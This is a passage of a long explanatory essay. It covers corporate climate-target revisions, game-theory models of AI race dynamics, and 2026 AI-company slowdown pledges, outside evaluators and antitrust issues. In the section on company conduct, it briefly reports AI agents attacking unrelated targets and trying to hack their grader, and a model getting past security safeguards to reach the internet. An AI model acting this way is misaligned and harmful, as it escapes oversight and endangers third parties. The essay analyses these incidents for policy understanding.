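The database also shows that 83% of companies that had announced at least one target had revised a target before it fell due. About 42% of the revisions made the target less ambitious, 15% made it more ambitious and the rest left the ambition unchanged. Anyone checking a target should therefore look for the original announcement as well as the latest report.

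### The retreat from targets

Most of the net-zero promises in the database came soon after the Biden administration set a national goal of net zero by 2050. The Trump administration has since dropped that goal, and some companies have weakened theirs. In 2025 PepsiCo moved its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050, and Walmart said it would probably miss its 2025 emissions target. TotalEnergies has said that current policies are too weak for it to proceed with its net-zero plan. Other companies made their promises conditional from the start. Constellation Energy, for example, promised carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements".

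Alliances of financial companies have done worse. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to align their lending with net zero by 2050. The six largest American banks left around the start of 2025, and the alliance closed that October. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock left, and later dropped its requirement that members aim for net zero by 2050. A bank that leaves an alliance may keep its own target, but outsiders lose a common standard for comparing that target with those of other banks.

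Most companies have not dropped their targets, but many are not moving towards them. Tonello reports that 58% of S&P 500 companies with scope 1 targets had flat or rising scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025. The figure was 62% for scope 3 and 40% for scope 2, where companies can buy clean electricity. Some may still catch up if they have scheduled large investments for the end of the decade. But only 24% of sustainability executives polled by The Conference Board, a business research group, were confident of meeting most of their goals. The executives most often gave cost as the reason for a possible delay.

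### Technology companies and AI

The companies building data centres for artificial intelligence made some of the most ambitious promises, and their emissions are rising fast.

| Company | Emissions in 2025 (million tonnes) | Change from 2024 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.8 | +16% | Net zero by 2040 |
| Microsoft | 20 | +25% | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 |
| Google | 18.8 | +18% | Halve emissions from 2019 and reach net zero by 2030 |
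| Meta | 11.9 | +45% | Net zero by 2030 |

The totals come from *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026), *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* (Day, 2026), *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026), and *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026).

Google's emissions were 81% above their 2019 level, according to ESG Dive. To reach half the 2019 level by 2030, Google would have to cut its emissions by 72% in five years, while its electricity demand is growing by 37% a year. Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* reports that Amazon's emissions were 58% above their 2019 level. Amazon's carbon intensity also rose, for the first time since the company began tracking it in 2019, so growth alone does not explain the increase.

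Meta's reported emissions depend heavily on the measure used. Since 2020 it has matched all its electricity use with renewable energy contracts, and the 11.9 million tonnes in the table take these into account. The location-based measure, which ignores them, gives 21.7 million tonnes. Meta promised that its scope 3 emissions in 2030 would be no higher than in 2021, but they have more than doubled from the 2021 level. It also had a validated target for scopes 1 and 2, and Clancy reports that it is far behind on that.

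In November 2026 Meta said it was reconsidering its target of reaching net zero by 2030. eNCA's *Meta says 'reevaluating' 2030 net zero target amid AI buildout* (2026) calls this the latest step in a broad corporate retreat from climate targets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have kept their long-term goals, though Microsoft signed a deal in June to power a data centre with a large new gas plant in Texas.

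A rise in reported emissions can partly reflect better accounting. Microsoft stopped buying a type of certificate that critics say does little to encourage new clean power, and its reported emissions went up as a result. A company that kept buying them would have reported lower emissions without polluting less.

Technology companies have also bought a great deal of clean energy, with record purchases in 2024 and 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Google estimates that its emissions in 2025 would have been five times larger without its clean-energy contracts and its efficiency improvements since 2018. Google made this estimate itself, and it credits climate policy with efficiency gains that a company with such large electricity bills would have wanted anyway. The contracts are more convincing evidence, especially those that helped finance new plants. Google's targets may have kept its emissions lower than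 they would otherwise have been and still have failed by a wide margin.

### Evidence that some targets lead to cuts

In the years after the Paris Agreement, companies with validated targets together reported cuts fast enough to fit its goals. Anders Bjørn and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, found that the companies' use of renewable energy certificates casts doubt on this record. They estimated that if companies kept using certificates at the same rate, 42% of the scope 2 cuts they had promised would not be real. The companies' other cuts could still be real.

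Share prices provide better evidence that some targets are more than publicity. Jiang, Kim and Lu, who had earlier studied the 2020 targets, examined 2,417 announcements of new targets from 2006 to 2023 in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025). In the five days around an announcement, the company's shares fell by an average of 0.24% relative to what the market's movements would predict. The fall was larger for more ambitious targets and for companies with a long record of publishing emissions. Investors apparently expected these companies to spend money to meet their targets.

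Investors seem to have been right about some of these companies. Emissions per dollar of revenue fell after companies announced targets, with the statistically significant reductions among those with more credible disclosures. Jiang and colleagues then made a stricter comparison, matching each company with three similar ones in its industry. The average reduction was no longer statistically significant, but the reduction among companies whose shares had fallen most at the announcement still was. Because the measure is emissions per dollar of revenue, some of these companies' total emissions may have risen.

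Executive pay may help explain which companies followed through. Among companies whose shares fell at the announcement, only those that linked pay to environmental or social goals later reduced their emissions per dollar significantly. These companies may have been more committed from the start, but a bonus that depends on the target does give managers a financial reason to meet it.

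## Judging whether a disaster that would hit the owners deters them

The argument that self-interest restrains owners looks strongest for extinction, because an AI system that killed everyone would also kill the people who built it. Some people in AI safety debates conclude that a rational, fully informed developer has no reason to race dangerously. They see ignorance as the main danger, because it is hard to predict what widely used AI systems will do over several decades.

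Developers would lose from a disaster too, but whether that deters them depends on what they would gain by taking the risk and what their rivals would do if they held back.

### What one percentage point of risk costs

Suppose the owner of an AI company values their own life at $1 billion, meaning they would pay about $10 million to avoid a 1% chance of death. A launch that adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction then costs the owner $10 million. If the world's 8 billion people value their lives at $1 million each, the same launch costs them $80 trillion in total. The owner bears about one part in 8 million of the harm, even with their life valued at a thousand times anyone else's.

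The owner's gain can easily exceed $10 million. Suppose the launch makes the company worth $1 billion more and the owner has 7% of the shares, the median for the technology company controllers Dharmapala and Khanna studied. The owner would gain $70 million, and would go ahead unless they valued their own life at more than $7 billion.

The launch might also benefit other people, for example through new medicines, and it would be worth the risk to society if those benefits came to more than $80 trillion. The owner's decision is sure to match society's only if the owner's share of the benefits equals their share of the harm. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. An owner with 7% of such a company gets 0.14% of the benefits, which is about 11,000 times their share of the harm. That owner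 would go ahead with any launch that brought the world more than about $7 billion, even though the risk would cost it $80 trillion.

Employees and customers face similar choices. AI Impacts describes someone deciding whether to cancel the largest AI model so far, which they think has a 1% chance of being an existential threat. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but cancelling would badly damage their career and remove only that 1% risk. In another example, a customer can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The customer believes such AI systems are gradually taking power away from humanity, but chooses the AI because one purchase adds so little to the problem. The harm may also come decades after the decision, leaving plenty of time to enjoy the reward.

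### What a selfish society would pay

A society of people as selfish as this owner could still spend a great deal on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the $10 million value that US government agencies commonly place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%.

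How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy would be to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

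Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. All these figures leave out future generations. When Jones added one future generation as large as today's population to the main example, the best amount rose to 29.5%.

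The 15.8% of GDP that Jones's citizens would pay to reduce the risk is more than $4 trillion a year in the United States. An owner who values their life at $1 billion would pay only about $3.3 million for the same reduction. The citizens are no less selfish, but each pays on the understanding that everyone else will too. Jones concludes that AI companies' actions have "clearly huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

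The simulations also give some support to those who stress ignorance of the risk. If the risk in the main example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend would be zero, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. But better information would not close the gap between the owner's $3.3 million and society's trillions.

### The risk that rivals already impose

People who reject the argument that self-interest deters developers often point to competition. A developer that holds back still faces the risk its rivals impose, so it considers only the risk it would add. It might also make enormous profits if it is slightly ahead of its rivals but go bankrupt if it is slightly behind.

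Suppose ten companies could each skip some safety tests. Each company that did so would earn its owner $20 million and add half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. For an owner who values their life at $1 billion, that added risk costs $5 million, so all ten skip the tests. The total risk rises by five points, which costs each owner $50 million, or $30 million more than they gained. All ten would be better off under a rule that made everyone run the tests, even before counting the harm to anyone else.

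Those who trust in self-interest accept that competition makes companies take more risk, but doubt that the best pace for society is much slower than the current one. They point out that export controls and tariffs already slow AI down, and that the politicians who get credit for them suffer little from the delay. Developers would also want AI's benefits, such as longer lives, even if they had no rivals. On this view, people who want to slow down mostly disagree with developers about how likely a disaster is or how much the benefits are worth. Barnett argues in *Matthew Barnett’s Shortform* that it is hard to name a technology that society clearly regulates too little, so AI will probably end up with too many rules.

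The argument from self-interest also implies that companies that wanted everyone to slow down, but could not risk doing so alone, would race for the time being and lobby for rules that slowed everyone. The person who proposed this test knew of no such lobbying and took its absence as a sign that the companies did not want a much slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several leading American AI companies have since called for slower development.

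This test can reveal whether the race harms the companies, but not whether it harms everyone else. Suppose each of the ten owners gained $60 million instead of $20 million from skipping the tests. That is more than the $50 million the combined risk costs each of them, so none would want a rule. The extra five points of risk would still cost the rest of the world $400 trillion. A company might also lobby for a slowdown for selfish reasons, such as wanting time to catch up.

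Both sides of this debate reject a permanent ban. Those who worry about competition expect most leaders who believe they are close to building very powerful AI would like to spend a year or two on safety testing if their rivals waited too.

### A race in which the shared loss cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the point about rivals mathematically. Two players, such as the United States and China, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at all kinds of intellectual work. The first to deploy it takes the whole prize. If the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, both players suffer the disaster.

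Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *π* the chance that the system is safe, and *D* each player's loss in a disaster. The expected payoffs are

*leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*follower: −(1 − π)D*

A player deploys once leading is better than following. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines and cancels out, which leaves

*V > I/π*

The size of the disaster therefore has no effect on when the race ends. A player with no rival would wait until deploying was worth the risk, which means until

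*V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π*

Someone who counted the losses of both players would wait longer still, until

*V > (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π*

Suppose deploying costs $90 billion and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. The table shows how large the prize must be in each case.

| Loss to each player in a disaster | Prize at which a racing player deploys | Prize at which a player with no rival deploys | Prize at which deploying is worthwhile for both players together |
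|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 trillion | $100 billion | $300 billion | $500 billion |
| $3.6 trillion | $100 billion | $500 billion | $900 billion |

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the gap between the first two thresholds, where a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Doubling the loss widens the gap from $200 billion to $400 billion, because the racing player's threshold doesn't change.

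Suppose the prize is worth $200 billion and each player would lose $1.8 trillion in a disaster. The leader expects to lose $90 billion and the follower $180 billion, so each would rather lead than follow. Both would lose nothing if neither deployed, but Tan's players don't compare leading with that outcome because each assumes the other will deploy.

The result depends mostly on this assumption. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike can expect peace to continue. The country then loses nothing by waiting, and the threshold for striking first rises with the damage a war would do. With the figures in the example, that threshold would be $300 billion instead of $100 billion.

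The loss also does not cancel if holding back would make the eventual system safer. Suppose a player could delay deployment long enough to cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 8%, even though the rival would still deploy in the end. Deploying now would then add two percentage points of risk, at a cost of $36 billion, and the threshold would rise to $140 billion. A larger disaster would strengthen the case for delay.

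In Tan's basic model, both players' systems are equally safe. If a player instead thinks its own system is 90% safe and its rival's 87%, the prize needed to make it hurry falls from $100 billion to $40 billion. A larger potential disaster then gives that player more reason to hurry, because it expects to reduce the risk by getting there first. If it thinks the rival's system is 93% safe, the prize needed rises to $160 billion.

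The threshold also depends on how the players would divide the prize. If the follower got a quarter of it, the racing player's threshold would double to $200 billion. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize as well as making the leader liable for harm.

The chance of a disaster still slows the race somewhat, because the leader gets no prize if the system is unsafe. If the system had only a 50% chance of being safe, a racing player would wait until the prize was worth $180 billion. But Tan predicts that a smaller AI disaster would barely slow the race if it only convinced both players that the worst case was worse than they had thought.

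The model fits the end of a race, when a player believes its rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. It is a poor guide to whether the players could have agreed to slow down earlier.

### When a shared loss can sustain restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models an earlier stage, when both countries can still choose caution. Each decides whether to develop AGI cautiously or to accelerate, without knowing the other's choice. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance of being first is *x*, less than half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of *c*.

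Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it also brings the loss *c*. A country therefore stays cautious, as long as its rival does, if

*c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)*

Suppose *A* is $1,000 billion, *B* is $200 billion and *x* is 25%. Accelerating then raises the expected prize by $200 billion. If *c* is $300 billion, a country's payoffs in billions of dollars are as follows.

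| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay cautious | 600 | 100 |
| Accelerate | 500 | 300 |

The country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is cautious or accelerates. In the right-hand column, the $300 billion loss is in both figures, so it doesn't affect the choice, as in Tan's model. In the left-hand column, the country bears the loss only if it accelerates, so a large enough loss deters it.

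If *c* were only $100 billion, a country with a cautious rival would get $700 billion by accelerating and $600 billion by staying cautious. Both countries would then accelerate whatever they expected the other to do, and each would get $500 billion instead of the $600 billion they would get if both stayed cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would do better by cooperating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China with the same type of game, in which cooperation would bring the highest growth but the two countries sabotage each other instead.

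A larger shared loss turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states competing over superintelligent AI face this kind of problem, so cooperating is in their interest. But in Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual caution and racing are both stable, so two countries that would each prefer mutual caution may still race because neither trusts the other.

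The model also assumes that both countries agree on how bad a disaster would be. If one puts the loss at $300 billion and the other at $100 billion, the less worried country accelerates whatever the other does, and the more worried one then does better by accelerating too. Ignorance and competition can therefore make each other worse, because one competitor who underestimates the risk can lead all the others to accelerate.

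Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is far off. In another version of the model, the countries choose a strategy and keep to it every round until AGI arrives, earning some income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is $100 billion, so accelerating would be profitable in a single round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is still stable if a cautious country earns at least $11 billion more per round than an accelerating one. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least $100 billion.

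Fudenberg and Koh apply similar reasoning to two companies that care only about profit and can at any time change how fast they develop AI. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced company's AI stays within what safety research can handle.

Suppose two companies are racing to develop AI. Racing raises a company's profits by 20% a year, a racing rival lowers them by 10%, and safety research advances at half the speed of a racing company. If both companies slow down to the speed of safety research, each gives up 5 percentage points of profit growth a year. A company that slows down alone gives up 10 points. Suppose too that the annual chance of disaster is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety research.

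| Annual chance of disaster when AI is ahead of safety research | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race |
| 5% to 10% | Either race or slow down together |
| Above 10% | Cannot keep racing, because the leader gains by slowing down |

The companies would race even at a disaster risk of 4% a year, or about a one-in-three chance within a decade. But these owners lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would find restraint easier if they also took harm to society into account.

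Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that secretly raced for a year while its rival kept to half speed would be half a year's progress ahead by the time the rival found out. If the risk is 5.5% a year and the companies discount future profits at 15%, restraint lasts only if each learns of the other's progress within about a year. At a risk of 7%, that delay can be more than four and a half years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator based at the company.

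Whether companies cooperate depends on more than the size of the disaster. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect companies to cooperate more readily if they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little from cheating and lose a lot if nobody cooperates. The threat of a shared catastrophe helps mainly with the last condition. In the two-country example, a country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates loses $200 billion, however bad the disaster would be.

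Being first may also be worth less than Tan assumes. Askell and colleagues, who were at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, note that companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and often do better. If the gap between first and second prize in the two-country example were $400 billion instead of $800 billion, a shared loss of just over $100 billion would be enough to sustain restraint. Askell and colleagues also find it implausible that companies care only about profit, and warn that treating them as if they did may lead them to behave that way.

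### Bank executives before 2008

Nobody can test these models on an extinction, but the 2008 financial crisis is a partial test of the broader claim that people with a lot to lose will avoid a disaster. Many bank chief executives held large stakes in their own banks.

Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied just under 100 American banks. On average, a chief executive's shares and options were worth more than eight times their total pay for 2006. Banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis and by some measures worse. The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crisis, and they lost a great deal of money. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had shares worth about $1 billion at their peak and sold them for about $61 million.

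Their failure to sell suggests that they did not see the crisis coming. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014), found similar evidence among less senior managers. Those who worked with mortgage-backed securities were no better than lawyers or stock analysts at timing the purchase and sale of their own homes. If they had known the mortgages were bad, they would probably have been more careful with their own property.

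Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that the losses on executives' remaining shares left out the money they had already received. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. This was more than their shares had been worth at the start of the period, so they made a large net gain even though both firms collapsed.

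The two accounts are compatible. Executives may have failed to foresee the crisis and also had less reason to look for it, because they had already made fortunes they would keep. The figures from Bebchuk and colleagues show that the value of an executive's stake just before a disaster can overstate how much that person stands to lose from years of taking risks. However, the figures cover only two firms and do not show that anyone knowingly gambled on a collapse.

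A stake in the bank also gave executives the shareholders' incentives, which differed from the public's. Shareholders keep the profits when a risky loan succeeds, but the bank's creditors and taxpayers may bear much of the loss if the bank fails and cannot pay its debts. This is the same judgment-proof problem that weakens lawsuits, and it could explain why banks did no better when their executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders'.

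The founder of an AI company can also sell shares before a disaster ruins the company, which could weaken the deterrent against anything short of extinction. Selling shares would not protect the founder from extinction, but that threat deters only a founder who recognises the danger in time. The bankers misjudged their risk despite having decades of data on house prices and mortgage defaults, and AI developers have no past AI catastrophe to help them estimate theirs.

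## Comparing what AI companies say about catastrophic risk with what they do

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast to be safe, but their companies kept advancing it. Since these leaders had warned of the danger themselves, ignorance cannot fully explain why their companies continued.

### What the companies said

In June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a mechanism that would let AI developers pause together. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

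The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all developers at once, but did not promise to slow down themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing methods for a joint slowdown without waiting for the government.

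On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

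Amodei proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, and promised that Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian states.

Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also endorsed slower development. By the following Monday, the idea was gaining support among the leaders of some of the world's largest AI companies, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. If we expect companies trapped in a race to lobby for a collective slowdown, these endorsements were at least a beginning, though endorsing a slowdown that nobody has yet designed requires very little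 of a company.

### What the companies delayed

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, to improve safety after a series of incidents.

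Self-interest alone could explain these delays. An agent that escapes may damage the company's own systems, and its victims may be able to trace the attack to the company. Responsible Care seems to have reduced chemical companies' accidents more than their routine emissions, possibly for a similar reason.

Anthropic's next delay is a better test because no incident forced it. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. It also wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei considered six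 weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

But Anthropic did not stop the rest of its research. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5% to 7% of the announced delay. He thought this estimate was slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The company made other sacrifices too. Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI's capabilities to safety work (reply to StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

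Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. He wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
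| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are Lifland's medians and are very uncertain. They assume companies keep to the waiting period throughout the time of rapid progress. The estimates in the lower row also assume the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

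Outsiders also cannot tell when Anthropic would otherwise have started the training run. A company whose run was late for an ordinary reason, such as a chip shortage, would have an incentive to present the delay as a sacrifice. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but only someone who had seen its plans could rule it out.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

On 5 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, reached this finding after spending 11 weeks interviewing Anthropic's staff and examining its internal data.

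According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

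Most of the progress came before Amodei's September essay, in which he cited the acceleration as a reason to slow down, so this does not show that Anthropic broke its word. But the later restraint was small by comparison. A company that had doubled its speed and then stopped all work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress that year as in a year at its old speed.

METR also criticised the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, concluding that it understated overall how much AI had accelerated the company's research. The public version described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speed-up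 was more than twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People who relied on the public report would have had less reason to suspect this than Anthropic did.

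### What outside evaluators can check

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, had reviewed another part of the August risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they also agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the low risk in July did not result from self-restraint, and it could rise as the models improve.

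The reviewers had worked only from an internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The company has since offered evaluators better terms. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to its employees'. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

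Redactions can still leave the public with little evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who wants a slower race, but the redactions mean that readers must take METR's word for much of its conclusion.

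Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges also doubts METR's independence because some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, some of whom use the building where METR works. METR accepts no payment from the companies, but they give it free use of their models.

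METR has since published findings unwelcome to Anthropic while the company was preparing to go public, so METR's evaluations serve a real purpose. But METR could not make Anthropic correct its report or slow its research. A regulator with legal powers like those of a bank regulator might have done so.

Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that a model has learned to pass them. More independence would not solve this problem. Evaluators can check whether a company waited 14 days, but they can't yet say with confidence whether its model was safe when the wait ended.

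### The antitrust obstacle

In the United States, an agreement among AI companies to slow down might be illegal, even if all of them wanted a slower pace. Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers could argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly deprives them of better ones, much as a cartel's agreement to produce less raises the prices they pay.

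Safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. Companies can set some technical standards together, but agreeing to limit the pace of progress is much closer to what the law forbids. In the September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

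A company can lawfully slow down alone. Companies can jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all, because the law generally protects such petitions. Companies that want a joint slowdown therefore have a legal reason to publish essays and lobby Congress instead of making a deal with each other.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will need to show more than similar statements, because companies can act alike without agreeing to.

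Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which would help companies unsure what they may discuss.

Antitrust law can explain why the companies have not made an agreement, but not how fast each one moves, because no antitrust rule prevents Anthropic from waiting 60 days instead of 14.

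### Three explanations

Observers have explained the gap between words and conduct in different ways, and each explanation makes its own predictions.

| Explanation | What the companies should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| They are caught in a race they would like to leave | Hold back only a little on their own, but support strict rules that bind them along with their rivals |
| They want rules that suit them | Support rules that burden rivals more or that replace stricter ones |
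| They have learned of new dangers | Change course soon after they learn of a danger, even if their rivals do not |

New information explains the timing best. OpenAI's September delay was a direct response to what one of its models had done. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, but he says the events of the summer changed his mind. New information doesn't explain, however, why Anthropic adopted a waiting period much shorter than the 60 days it wants the law to require. If the company were responding only to the danger, it would have as much reason to wait 60 days before Congress acted as afterwards.

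Competition explains that difference, because a company that waits loses much less ground if its rivals wait too. Lotz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

But Anthropic also helps set the pace of the race. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its competitors copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and finds that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. OpenAI decided to take in outside evaluators a month after Anthropic did, which fits this account, although the White House had also encouraged the industry to take similar steps. The strategy is more effective if Anthropic stays ahead, but Amodei concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the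 whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's standards are inadequate.

People suspected companies of wanting rules that suit them well before the 2026 statements. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage. The strongest evidence for this view appeared a year later, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

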